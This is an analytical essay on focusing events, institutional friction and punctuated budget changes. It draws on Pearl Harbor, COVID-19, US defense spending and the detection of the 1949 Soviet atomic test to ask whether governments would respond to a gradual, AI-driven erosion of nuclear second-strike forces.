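# Focusing events and gradual threats: what moves governments to respond, and whether an AI-driven counterforce buildup would

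## Focusing events, gradual threats and the secure second strike

Nuclear-armed states deter one another by keeping some weapons safe enough to fire back after an attack. Suppose a rival gets slightly better each month at finding and destroying those weapons. In January it could destroy 60 percent of them, in February 60.5 percent, and so on for some years until almost none would survive. The threatened government has no obvious date on which to act, because no month looks much worse than the one before, and a minister who asks for emergency money in March has to explain why it wasn't needed in February.

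Research, mostly on floods, oil spills and epidemics, supports a weaker version of the popular belief that governments respond to a danger only after a shock. The usual examples are Pearl Harbor and the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which are said to have prompted a response because they came suddenly. If the popular belief is right, governments are unlikely to respond to a slow buildup of the power to destroy nuclear forces. A buildup driven by artificial intelligence could be even less likely to prompt a response, since it might consist of software improvements that nobody can photograph.

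### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transportation policy. He wanted to know why officials take up some problems and not others. Sometimes they learn of a problem from an indicator, which is a statistic that tracks it over time, such as the unemployment rate. Sometimes they learn of it from feedback on programs that are already running. Often neither is enough, and it takes a focusing event to push officials to address the problem.

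Kingdon's idea of an event was loose, covering crises and disasters but also policymakers' personal experiences and symbols that suddenly catch on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, thinks this is too broad. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he proposes dropping the symbols and personal experiences because they do not happen at a definable time and place.

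Most disaster researchers use Birkland's definition from his 1997 book *After Disaster*. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. Suddenness makes people notice, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *During Disaster* that it also helps the officials responsible, who can blame chance rather than their own neglect. The event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community of interest. A plane crash fits this better than a year of road deaths, even though flying is safer than driving, because the crash harms all its victims in one place on one day. Policymakers and the public also learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials have little chance to manage the news before it gets out.

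Birkland calls focusing events *potential* because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. He looks for an event's effects over the following two years. The theory is therefore much better at explaining the past than at predicting anything. Arguments from famous cases can also mislead, because a sample that includes only shocks that changed policy cannot show how often shocks do so.

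### Policy windows, and how often they stay shut

A government needs more than attention to act. Kingdon described problems, proposed solutions and politics as streams that run mostly separately. A policy window is a short period in which the three come together and large change is possible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, stress the role of "policy entrepreneurs", who spend time, energy and money connecting their preferred solution to whatever problem has just come up. A window can open because of an event, a change in an indicator or, as Signé (2026) notes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a change of elected leaders.

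Policies adopted after an event were often proposed before it. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the American right had wanted many of its provisions for years, according to Birkland. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004, well after Congress had passed that law and created the Department of Homeland Security. An event can also get credit for a change that came before it. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones which found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was, for practical purposes, dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island reactor accident that people often say killed it.

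Some events do prompt governments to act, as the popular theory holds. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But school shootings have drawn enormous attention and led to little policy change. After the Columbine shooting of 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding, while Congress mostly confined itself to penalties and money for school security. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. What happened next varied a good deal with the type of event and how the interested groups were organized.

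Repeated events may matter more than rare ones. O'Donovan (2017), in *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, studied when American states adopted policies to buy out flood-prone land, and built indices of the disasters each state had been through in the previous ten years. DeLeo and colleagues cite this work for the claim that one-off events tend not to open windows for policy change, while accumulated experience does, including the experience of neighboring jurisdictions. O'Donovan's own summary is milder. It supports the classic view that an event can trigger change, and adds an "exploratory" finding that events summed over the three years before a policy change also matter. Single shocks can therefore work, but a string of middling incidents might have the same effect as a big one, and a gradual threat is more likely to produce such a string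 than a single shock like Pearl Harbor.

The broadest test gives the theory less support. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared the natural disasters of 2007–2011 in 85 countries with the change in each country's disaster policy between that period and 2011–2015. They measured events, deaths, people affected and economic losses against each country's own long-run average. Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve their policies more, and if anything improved them slightly less. Most countries, 63 of the 85, reported some improvement, whether or not they had suffered a shock. Governments scored their own policies on a five-point scale, so the scores call for some caution. The average also hides big differences between countries. Chile and Japan had comparable disasters relative to their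 past, but Chile's score rose sharply while Japan's barely moved. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that disasters reliably bring reform.

One reason may be that recovery uses up the money and time that prevention would need. Galanis et al. (2026) formally model this kind of gap in climate policy, where a flood or wildfire can raise voters' fear of climate change without speeding up the policies that would slow it. The equivalent worry for a military threat would be that even a thoroughly alarmed government might spend the money on the wrong thing.

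### Slow threats and the COVID-19 test

A gradual threat grows in small steps, none of which is alarming by itself. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) describe a similar idea, the "creeping crisis": a threat that develops over time and space, that smaller events foreshadow, that gets varying amounts of attention, and that authorities only partly address. They see an advantage in the slow pace, which gives authorities time to act, but authorities may not use it. Officials can even make things worse by handling an early symptom well, because attention then fades while the underlying threat keeps growing. AIDS spread in the United States for years before the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis, which by Boin and colleagues' account took the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985.

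DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked COVID-19, a slow-starting threat, against Birkland's definition of a focusing event while the pandemic was still going on. They found that it mostly did not fit. A pandemic is rare, and this one plainly did harm and revealed more to come. But it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is. China reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and the first American case came three weeks later. The pandemic also struck the whole world rather than one area. American health officials knew about it before most of the public did, since heavy news coverage began only in February and March.

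To measure attention, the team then counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian influenza and swine influenza in each of 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They searched the *Congressional Record*, which logs what members say on the floor of Congress, and the headlines and opening paragraphs of the *New York Times*. They then used a regression to relate these counts to the number of people who caught each disease. The team reports that an increase of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 percent more *Times* stories. Those percentages are doubtful, because models of this type normally work on a logarithmic scale, on which the same coefficients would mean roughly a doubling and a thirtyfold rise. Either way, attention clearly rose with cases, though the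 estimates rest on only nine months of the pandemic.

A threat that did not meet most of the definition of a focusing event still took over the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to how fast cases piled up. They argue that indicators and events lie on a continuum, and that an indicator that rises fast enough affects politicians much as a disaster does. People did not follow every daily count, but they noticed milestones such as the first 100,000 cases or the first 100,000 deaths. Their typology sorts problems by how fast the indicators rise and how long the effects last.

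| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicators rise gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from American policymakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare before the disaster |
| **Indicators rise rapidly** | SARS, most natural disasters, terrorist attacks: a burst of attention that soon fades | COVID-19: several policy windows, used mainly for relief |

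The regression only partly fits this scheme. The paper names the 2009 swine influenza and the 2014 Ebola epidemic as outbreaks that escalated fast and so resembled events, but neither had a statistically significant effect in the model for Congress. Avian influenza, the paper's example of a slow threat, did. An increase of one standard deviation, about eight human cases, was associated with a larger rise in congressional mentions than 685 cases of SARS. Perhaps a few cases of a disease that experts dread count for more than many cases of a milder one. Congress talked about this slow threat, and policymakers also revisited how the government organizes itself for health emergencies and the liability laws for vaccines.

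The response to COVID-19 was far larger but weaker on prevention. Congress passed eleven laws between March and August 2020. The first, worth $8.3 billion, took two days from introduction to signature, and a later one came to about $2 trillion. Nearly all the money went to relief, testing and care. In the paper's assessment, none of it changed institutions to prevent the next pandemic. This is evidence against the idea that a gradual threat is always worse than a sudden one. Although a fast crisis gets funding, a slow one can leave time to prepare if someone is tracking the data.

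### Counterforce and the second strike

The most important measure of a nuclear force is how many of its weapons would survive an attack. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy very nearly all of the opponent's weapons, because even a few dozen warheads could kill millions of people. Striking first makes little sense while no rival can do that. Once a rival can, or is close to it, both sides have reasons to strike early in a crisis, because the rival could win by striking first and the other side could lose its weapons on the ground if it waited.

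How hard it is for an attacker to destroy nuclear weapons depends on where they are based. Silos, the underground concrete shafts that hold missiles, cannot move and are visible to satellites. They rely on their strength to survive, so more accurate weapons threaten them. Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles and can scatter from their bases. A blast that a silo would survive would wreck a truck, so mobile launchers rely on the attacker not knowing where they are, and better surveillance threatens them. Submarines hide in the ocean and are vulnerable to a navy that can track them. An attacker could also try to cut the communications that carry the order to fire. Missile defenses would help the attacker too, because they could shoot down the few missiles that a first strike had missed.

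The number of silos that would survive an attack can decline undramatically. If a country has 400 silos, a rival aims two warheads at each, and each warhead independently has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, 100 silos survive. If better guidance raises that chance to 60 percent, 64 survive. The number falls to 36 at 70 percent, 16 at 80 percent and 4 at 90 percent. Each upgrade destroys fewer additional silos than the one before (36, then 28, 20 and 12), so anyone who counted silos lost per upgrade would think the problem was easing.

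Nothing in that sequence is sudden, and none of it does any harm unless war comes. Officials with access to secret intelligence would see it long before the public. Like COVID-19, it fails most of Birkland's definition, but it lacks the steep rise in visible cases that made up for this in 2020. Avian influenza is a closer match because it rose slowly and gave years of warning, but health agencies published the flu cases. A government with silos can at least estimate the accuracy of a rival's missiles by watching its tests, while one with submarines may have no figure at all, because a navy that has learned to follow them gains most by keeping this secret.

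## Why government responses come in jumps

A government can have good data on a growing threat and still do nothing about it for years. Political scientists attribute this to institutional friction, which is the difficulty of noticing a problem, deciding what to do and getting enough people to agree. Friction keeps policy in place while pressure builds, and when policy does change, it tends to change a lot. Researchers use the term "punctuation" for a change far larger than the usual yearly adjustment.

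If pressure does build up, a slow threat should eventually force a response even without a sudden attack like Pearl Harbor. Whether this happens depends mostly on what officials compare the threat with.

### The costs of acting

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, divide friction into four costs. Cognitive costs arise because attention is limited, and officials who are not watching a problem do not know they have a decision to make. Once they know, they face the information costs of finding out how bad the problem is and what they could do. Decision costs are the costs of reaching agreement, including those the constitution imposes by requiring both houses of Congress and the president to approve a law. Transaction costs are the costs of carrying out what officials have agreed. Jones and colleagues think transaction costs are small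 in a democracy compared with decision costs, so they count the two together.

Suppose a rival is getting better at finding mobile missiles. An analyst has to notice, an agency has to pay for a study, the armed services have to decide which of them gives up money for a remedy, and Congress has to vote for it. Any of these steps can delay a response for years.

The same friction also produces big changes, for a less obvious reason. Jones and colleagues compare policy to earthquakes. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place while the forces beneath keep pushing, so strain builds until the plates slip a long way at once. In politics, the strain is unmet need. Opponents also behave differently as pressure grows, according to Jones and Baumgartner (2005). They may not bother to block a trivial change, and they will fight a large one, but if the pressure becomes strong enough, some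 of them start to support the change and push for more than the problem calls for.

Social Security, the American pension program, followed this pattern in the 1940s. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman pressed for expansion, advisory commissions backed it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. But between 1939 and 1950 Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Then in 1950 it raised benefits by 77 percent and greatly widened coverage. Real spending rose 25 percent in the next fiscal year and 37 percent the year after. Jones and colleagues mention no disaster that triggered the expansion, so it looks like a jump without a focusing event.

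### A threshold and two baselines

Jones and Baumgartner, with the political scientist James Stimson, simulated friction on a computer. In each period the program draws a random signal, which represents the news about a problem that reaches the government. If the signal passes a threshold, policy responds in full. Otherwise, policy responds partly or not at all, and the program adds the unanswered part to the next signal.

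Suppose a threat only grows, by 3 units a year. Policy doesn't change while the gap between the threat and the policy is below 10 units, and closes the whole gap once it passes 10. One government measures how much the threat has grown since its own last response, while another measures only how much it has grown since the year before. All the numbers in this table are made up for illustration.

| Year | Threat | Gap since last response | Policy change | Growth since last year | Policy change |
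|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The government that measures from its last response does nothing for three years, then makes a change of 12 in the fourth year and another in the eighth. The government that looks only at yearly growth never acts, because no single year's growth passes the threshold. By the eighth year it has left 24 units of threat unaddressed, and it would not act even if the total were 240.

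The second government, which compares each year with the last, would respond only if the threat grew by more than 10 units in a single year. It therefore fits the popular belief that governments respond only to shocks. A government that remembers where it started also responds to a slow threat, late but in full. Either government would have responded to COVID-19, because cases rose so fast.

A bureaucracy that has come to see last year's level of threat as normal behaves like the government that never acts. Budget offices encourage this habit, since they usually start from last year's budget and argue about the increase. But a new minister has no last year to compare with, and may be shocked by a total that the permanent staff are used to. The minister's reaction also depends on whether the staff report how many silos would survive an attack, or only how many more the rival's latest upgrade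 could destroy.

Small responses can delay the large one, and in the meantime officials can truthfully say they are doing something. If the government that measures from its last response also meets a third of each year's growth, the gap widens by 2 units a year instead of 3, and the jump comes in the fifth year rather than the fourth.

In the simulation, signals can point either way, so pressure sometimes cancels out and the problem passes. A threat that only grows keeps adding pressure in the same direction, which should help it get a response. If officials do keep track of what they have left undone, friction should delay their response to such a threat but not prevent it permanently.

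### The evidence from budgets

Researchers cannot observe friction directly, so they infer it from the sizes of many policy changes. If a government adjusted smoothly to many separate influences, the sizes of its changes would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should produce more tiny changes and more huge ones than this, and fewer moderate ones.

Kurtosis measures this shape. It is the average of the fourth power of each change's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Because of the fourth power, a few extreme values can dominate the result. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 50 of 100 programs grow by 1 percent and the other 50 shrink by 1 percent, kurtosis is 1. If 98 programs stay the same, one grows by 10 percent and one shrinks by 10 percent, kurtosis is 50.

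Jones and colleagues assembled 15 data sets, with 305,486 observations, on American budgets, laws, congressional hearings, news coverage, elections and share prices. Every distribution had a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis averaged 72 for budgets, 23 for policy processes such as hearings and laws, and 6 for what the paper calls inputs (elections, markets and newspaper coverage). This is roughly the order to expect if friction causes the jumps, since a newspaper can change what it covers more easily than Congress can change a budget. The order within each group fits this explanation less well. Hearings had a higher kurtosis than laws, although it is easier to hold a hearing than to pass a law. Laws ranked above hearings under a second method, which fits a curve to each distribution.

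Causes other than friction can produce the same shape. Jones and colleagues point out that fads and bandwagons also lead to extreme changes, and that their method cannot separate these from friction. They also pooled many programs, which can raise kurtosis by itself. If half the programs in a budget have normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and the other half 10 percent, the pool has a kurtosis of about 5.6 without any friction, though that is still far below 72. Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, found that removing artifacts of this kind from American federal budget data changed the overall shape only slightly. *Explaining Punctuations*, a related paper on the federal budget, found that the jumps do not all come from one turbulent period.

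The pattern holds outside the United States. *A general empirical law of public budgets* (2009) compared budget changes in many Western democracies and found mostly small adjustments with occasional very large ones, in both parliamentary and presidential systems. Increases came in bigger jumps than cuts in most countries, and local governments were less prone to jumps than national ones. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) found that in Belgium, Denmark and the United States, friction grows as a proposal moves toward a final decision.

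The "law" in the first title is a power law, in which each doubling of the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor. This part of the finding is less secure. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn that researchers can easily see a power law in a graph with logarithmic scales when the data do not support one, and Breunig and Jones had both worked on the 2009 comparison. Large jumps could still be common even if the exact formula is wrong.

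None of this shows whether a given jump was a delayed response to slow pressure or a quick response to a shock. Jones and Baumgartner argue that outside shocks cannot explain the overall pattern, because if officials weighed several kinds of information about equally, even very uneven information would add up to something close to a bell curve. In their simulation, five equally weighted indicators gave a kurtosis of 2.94. When one indicator got 80 percent of the weight and the others 5 percent each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. They call this heavy reliance on one indicator "indicator lock", and it means officials can produce jumps through poor attention alone. For example, a defense ministry that mainly counted a rival's missiles could overlook years of improvement in their accuracy and then have to catch up all at once.

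The argument is weaker for military spending, because a war affects a defense budget so much more than anything else that nobody could weigh it equally with other influences. The simulation also gave less extreme results than real budgets do, so this simple kind of friction cannot fully explain the jumps. Finding out what moves defense spending requires looking at the jumps individually.

### Wars, presidents and defense spending

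Travis Sharp, a defense budget analyst, did this in 2019 for United States defense spending since 1950. He divided the budget into categories and compared the annual changes in each with a normal distribution. He counted a large change as a punctuation if changes of that size were more common than in a normal distribution. He discarded three cases in which officials had merely moved money between categories.

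Four punctuations remained:

- Truman's buildup for the Korean War
- Eisenhower's cuts after that war
- Kennedy's civil-defense buildup in the 1962 budget
- the cuts under the first President Bush after the Gulf War and the Cold War

Sharp concludes that a punctuation requires either a change in war policy or a new president. Both draw policymakers' attention and can break up the circle of officials, interest groups and experts who normally control an area of policy.

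Two of the four were cuts, and one of the two increases came during a war. Kennedy's increase was therefore the only large peacetime response to a threat in more than sixty years. Sharp studied it most closely because, without a war, it was the case where his theory was least likely to hold.

Kennedy took office in January 1961, after the Soviet ability to strike American cities had been growing for years. In July, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, he told a television audience that he would ask Congress for money to find and stock fallout shelters. He also moved responsibility for most civil defense from the White House to the Pentagon. Funding jumped but soon fell back. Sharp credits both the president's own push and the rising tension. Because the two coincided, it is hard to say whether either alone would have been enough.

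This case is weak evidence. The 1962 change was in "defense-wide" spending, the part of the Pentagon budget that does not belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force, and civil defense made up only 14 percent of that. New offices for civilian oversight of the military also contributed to the change. It fell just short of a punctuation by Sharp's own test, by 0.00005 on the scale of probability density, but he included it anyway.

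Sharp argues that a punctuation requires a new president or a change in war policy, but that condition is also fairly easy to meet. Presidents serve eight years at most, and by his count the United States was at war in 25 of the 66 fiscal years from 1950 to 2015. If at least one of the two held in half of all years, four randomly timed punctuations would all fall in such years one time in sixteen. The four cases are therefore only suggestive evidence for his claim.

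A new president is not enough to produce a jump in defense spending. *Explaining Punctuations* suggests that new leaders may want to make their mark on spending, especially if they disagree with their predecessors. Before his first budget, Donald Trump promised a historic military buildup. But in *Modest and balanced*, Sharp (2026) describes the 2017–2020 buildup in those terms and concludes that the status quo in defense policy is "highly stable and resistant to change".

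Even so, a new president gives a government a chance to respond to a slow threat without a shock. A president who comes from outside may judge the threat by its full size, which the permanent staff no longer do. The United States gets a new president at least every eight years, but countries whose leaders stay for decades get this chance less often.

### Change that builds up over years

Sharp's list surprisingly includes neither the Reagan buildup of the 1980s nor the growth in spending after September 11, 2001. Both were large but took several years, and a year-by-year method tends to miss that kind of change.

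*How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) groups 3,699 annual changes in 60 categories of American federal spending between 1947 and 2014 into runs in which a budget kept moving in the same direction. It ignores a reversal if the next year more than made up for it. Almost 65 percent of the changes belonged to runs of four years or more. If budgets were equally likely to rise or fall each year, regardless of the year before, about 31 percent of changes would belong to unbroken runs that long, and somewhat more once single-year reversals were ignored. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the long runs, though many budgets simply grow with the population or the economy.

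Steady growth produced larger total increases than short bursts did. In growing runs of four years or more, the median increase was 6.8 percent a year and 112 percent in total. In shorter growing runs, the medians were 12.1 percent a year and 31 percent in total. Jumps can also be temporary, as Kennedy's was. Segal and Baumgartner cite Flink and Robinson's study of more than 1,000 Texas school districts, which found that districts immediately reversed a significant number of their budget jumps.

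Officials evidently can keep raising a budget year after year, but budget changes were just as jumpy inside these long runs as outside them. Segal and Baumgartner measured this with L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that depends less on single extreme values. It is 0.123 for a normal distribution, and it was 0.584 inside the long runs and 0.574 outside them. A budget for a gradual threat can therefore move in the right direction for a decade while falling behind the threat in most years and catching up in a few.

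The largest runs combined steady growth with jumps. Six of the 202 long growing runs accounted for half of the group's total percentage growth. One was housing assistance, which rose from $326 million in 1954 to almost $147 billion in 1975, in 2009 dollars, mostly in a single jump at the end. Medicare, the health program for older Americans, grew far more evenly from the late 1960s to 2014. Unlike spending on weapons programs, Medicare spending rises by formula as more people qualify and treatment gets more expensive, so Congress does not have to notice a problem and agree on a remedy each time.

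Some governments have adjusted to slow pressure without a formula. Segal and Baumgartner cite research by Cashore and Howlett on forestry in the Pacific Northwest, where officials tightened logging rules step by step as demands to protect endangered species grew, eventually transforming the policy. They also cite Skogstad's comparison of farm policy in the 1990s, when Europe gradually changed its system of support and kept it, while the United States held on to its own until opponents overthrew it. Segal and Baumgartner regard adjustment this well judged as the exception.

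American defense spending may now be another case of gradual response. Sharp's *Unstable Equilibrium* describes a decade of upward drift as military competition with China has intensified. Russia invaded Ukraine in the same decade, so China cannot be the only reason. The drift shows that a defense budget can grow alongside a slow threat without a war involving large numbers of American troops, but not that the extra money was enough or that it went to the weapons most at risk.

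## Pearl Harbor and the Korean War

The United States had begun mobilizing before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, on December 7, 1941. By then it had been drafting men for more than a year, and its shipyards were already building many of the ships that would serve in the Pacific war. These dates contradict the popular story, in which Americans ignored years of aggression in Europe and Asia and mobilized only after their own fleet was bombed. Even so, the attack is usually cited as proof that a shock can move a government to act.

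### The mobilization before the attack

Americans did ignore the early part of the threat, at least in their budgets. Hitler announced Germany's rearmament in 1935, and Japan invaded China in 1937. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* puts American defense spending at $0.9 billion in 1934 and $1.7 billion in 1939. But the economy was also recovering from the Depression, so defense rose only from 1.4 to 1.8 percent of GDP, based on the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* series.

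The change came in the summer of 1940. Germany attacked France on May 10, and France signed an armistice on June 22. Americans had relied on the French army and the British navy to keep Germany away from the Atlantic, and now Britain seemed likely to fall too. Days after German troops entered Paris, the head of the Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, asked Congress to expand the fleet. The House approved the expansion unanimously, and in July President Roosevelt signed it as the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized about 70 percent more ships. In September Congress passed the country's first peacetime draft. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 let the president supply arms to any country whose defense he considered vital to the United States.

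The table below gives defense spending and its share of GDP by calendar year, from the bureau's two series. The last column comes from an official table of budget outlays, *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, which has no defense figure for 1939. That column uses fiscal years, which then ended on June 30, so fiscal 1941 ended five months before the attack.

| Year | Defense spending ($ billions) | Share of GDP, calendar year | Share of GDP, fiscal year |
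|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1.7 | 1.8% | – |
| 1940 | 2.8 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 1941 | 15.4 | 11.9% | 5.6% |
| 1942 | 53.5 | 32.2% | 17.8% |
| 1943 | 86.8 | 42.7% | 37.0% |
| 1944 | 97.3 | 43.3% | 37.9% |

Defense outlays nearly quadrupled in fiscal 1941, from $1.7 billion to $6.4 billion, according to *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt*. Spending grew by a factor of 5.5 in calendar 1941, though the attack came only three and a half weeks before the year ended. This was the largest proportional increase in the bureau's series, which begins in 1929.

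How much of the mobilization came before Pearl Harbor depends on the measure. Defense spending rose by about 42 percentage points of GDP between 1939 and 1944, and only 10 of those points came by the end of 1941. But in dollars, spending grew ninefold in the two years to 1941 and sixfold in the next three. The share of GDP is more useful for dating the shift to a war economy. Growth in dollars better shows when the government stopped treating the threat as routine, and it suggests 1940.

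The fall of France was itself a shock, so the American response to it is not evidence that governments respond to gradual threats. It fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It took six weeks, almost nobody had expected it, and the public read about it in the newspapers at about the same time as officials did. The harm fell on another country, but it revealed the possibility of harm to the United States. The defense share of GDP had barely moved during six years of German and Japanese expansion, but it rose after France fell. The popular story is therefore wrong about which event prompted the response, and also wrong that a country has to be attacked itself before it responds.

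### What the attack changed

Before December 1941 the buildup had weak political support. In August the House voted 203 to 202 to keep drafted men in the army beyond their first year. The draft law also barred the army from sending those men outside the Western Hemisphere, except to American territories. The day after the attack, Congress declared war on Japan with one vote against, and within a week it lifted the limit on where draftees could serve.

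Pearl Harbor therefore settled whether Americans would fight and how much they would give up for the war. Defense spending rose from 11.9 percent of GDP to 32.2 percent in a single year, which Congress probably would not have approved in peacetime. But the attack did not cause all of the rise. Weapons take years to build, and much of what the armed forces received in 1942 and 1943 came from orders and factories from 1940 and 1941. The aircraft carrier *Essex*, for example, joined the fleet at the end of 1942, but workers had laid its keel in April 1941.

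The United States might also have entered the war without Pearl Harbor. By the autumn of 1941, American destroyers were escorting convoys across the Atlantic, and on October 31 a German submarine sank the destroyer *Reuben James*, killing about a hundred sailors. The attack was sudden and killed Americans, but Congress did not declare war over it, and few people remember it as a turning point.

### Signals and noise

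The US government was already arming against Japan but still failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. The best-known explanation is Roberta Wohlstetter's book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). According to an account from the History News Network, she relied on the 39 volumes of the 1945–46 congressional hearings and had the nuclear age in mind. Her husband Albert studied nuclear strategy at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and both worried that a Soviet first strike could catch American forces on the ground.

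Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the intelligence that pointed to what was about to happen, from noise, the mass of reports that pointed elsewhere. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and in September 1941 they intercepted a request from Tokyo for its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. The request looks like preparation for an air raid in hindsight, but Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in other ports too, and much better evidence pointed to attacks on Southeast Asia, the Philippines or the Soviet Union. When Washington sent Hawaii a war warning on November 27, the army commander there prepared for sabotage and parked his planes close together so that guards could watch them. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators reported a large group of aircraft, and the officer on duty assumed they were American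 bombers due from California.

A made-up example shows how much damage noise can do. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 500, and a certain kind of report arrives in 80 percent of the weeks before an attack but also in 10 percent of all other weeks. An analyst who receives such a report should put the chance of an attack at

0.002 × 0.8 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.1) = 1.6 percent.

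Two reports of this quality from independent sources raise the probability to 11 percent, and three raise it to 51 percent. Three reports that all go back to one rumor should raise it no more than one report would. The analyst also has to decide whether to warn now or wait for more evidence while the situation changes, a choice that *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2015) models mathematically.

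David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, denied that the important signals were there. In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), he pointed out that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan's diplomats did not know of the plan, so reading their messages could not reveal it. In his view the United States failed to collect the right information, and careful analysis could not have made up for that. *Constructing Cassandra*, a later book by Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn on failures at the CIA, raises another objection. According to a summary on a biographical page, *Roberta Mary (Morgan) Wohlstetter (born 1912)*, the hypotheses analysts use to sort signals from noise come from their agency's own culture and identity and are not entirely rational.

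Kahn's objection is the more serious for Pearl Harbor itself, because the Honolulu message is suggestive only to someone who knows what happened next. Wohlstetter's account may fit a gradual threat better. A slow improvement in a rival's weapons produces years of scattered reports, most of which can be read as innocent or unimportant. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword to her book that the attack was sudden, while the failure to anticipate it had built up slowly across the whole government. After the attack, nobody had to argue about which reports had been signals, but officials watching a slow buildup never get the benefit of hindsight unless a war starts.

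### How a filter caught the Soviet bomb

Eight years later, American officials learned of the Soviet Union's secret first atomic test within days, although their own analysts had expected a Soviet bomb to be years away. The CIA's estimates of 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, and Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, reports that the agency's analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on September 20.

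The detection system existed because a few officials had pressed for it before there was anything to detect. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to prevent an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and in 1947 General Eisenhower gave the air force the job of finding foreign nuclear explosions. Weather planes began to carry filter papers to trap radioactive dust. On September 3, 1949, one of them flew from Japan to Alaska, where technicians measured 85 radioactive counts per minute on a filter. The alert level was 50, and had been 100 until August 1, according to Northrup and Rock in the CIA's internal journal. A second filter from the same plane gave a reading of 153.

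This was the system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused all of the previous 111. After so many false alarms, the staff could easily have explained this one away. But unlike the analysts Wohlstetter describes, they could check the signal again cheaply, by sending up more planes. By September 16 they had flown 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Laboratories examined and dated the dust, and weather experts traced it back to Soviet territory.

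The system nearly lost its funding at the same time. By Northrup and Rock's account, the air force had asked for $30 million to develop it and got $6 million, and a committee that controlled research funds thought other projects deserved the money more. A study panel then recommended cutting the program's budget below what it had already committed. The order to stop further spending went out by September 16, while the laboratories were still examining the samples, and the staff had to persuade the board's chairman to withdraw it.

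Some "high-level doubters" did not want to accept that the American monopoly was over, according to the Modern War Institute, which doubts that any comparable filter will exist for advanced AI. A panel under Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military science, reviewed the evidence and agreed that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. The Naval Research Laboratory later separated plutonium from rainwater collected in Alaska, and its composition ruled out a reactor accident.

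On September 9, the CIA's director had told Truman about the strange radioactivity in a report that Foreign Policy later highlighted. The public learned of it on September 23. Officials were still discussing the timing of an announcement that day when a caller warned them that a rumor would be out within an hour. Truman (1949) told Americans in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* that other nations had always been expected to develop atomic energy in time. The Soviet leadership had hoped to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own program, and was probably stunned to hear about it from Truman.

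An explosion in a remote part of Kazakhstan became a public event because the United States had built the means to detect it and the president chose to announce it. Without the filters, American officials might have learned of the growth of Soviet nuclear power through a series of disputed estimates. The filters could reveal a test, but not how many bombs followed.

### NSC-68 and the defense budget

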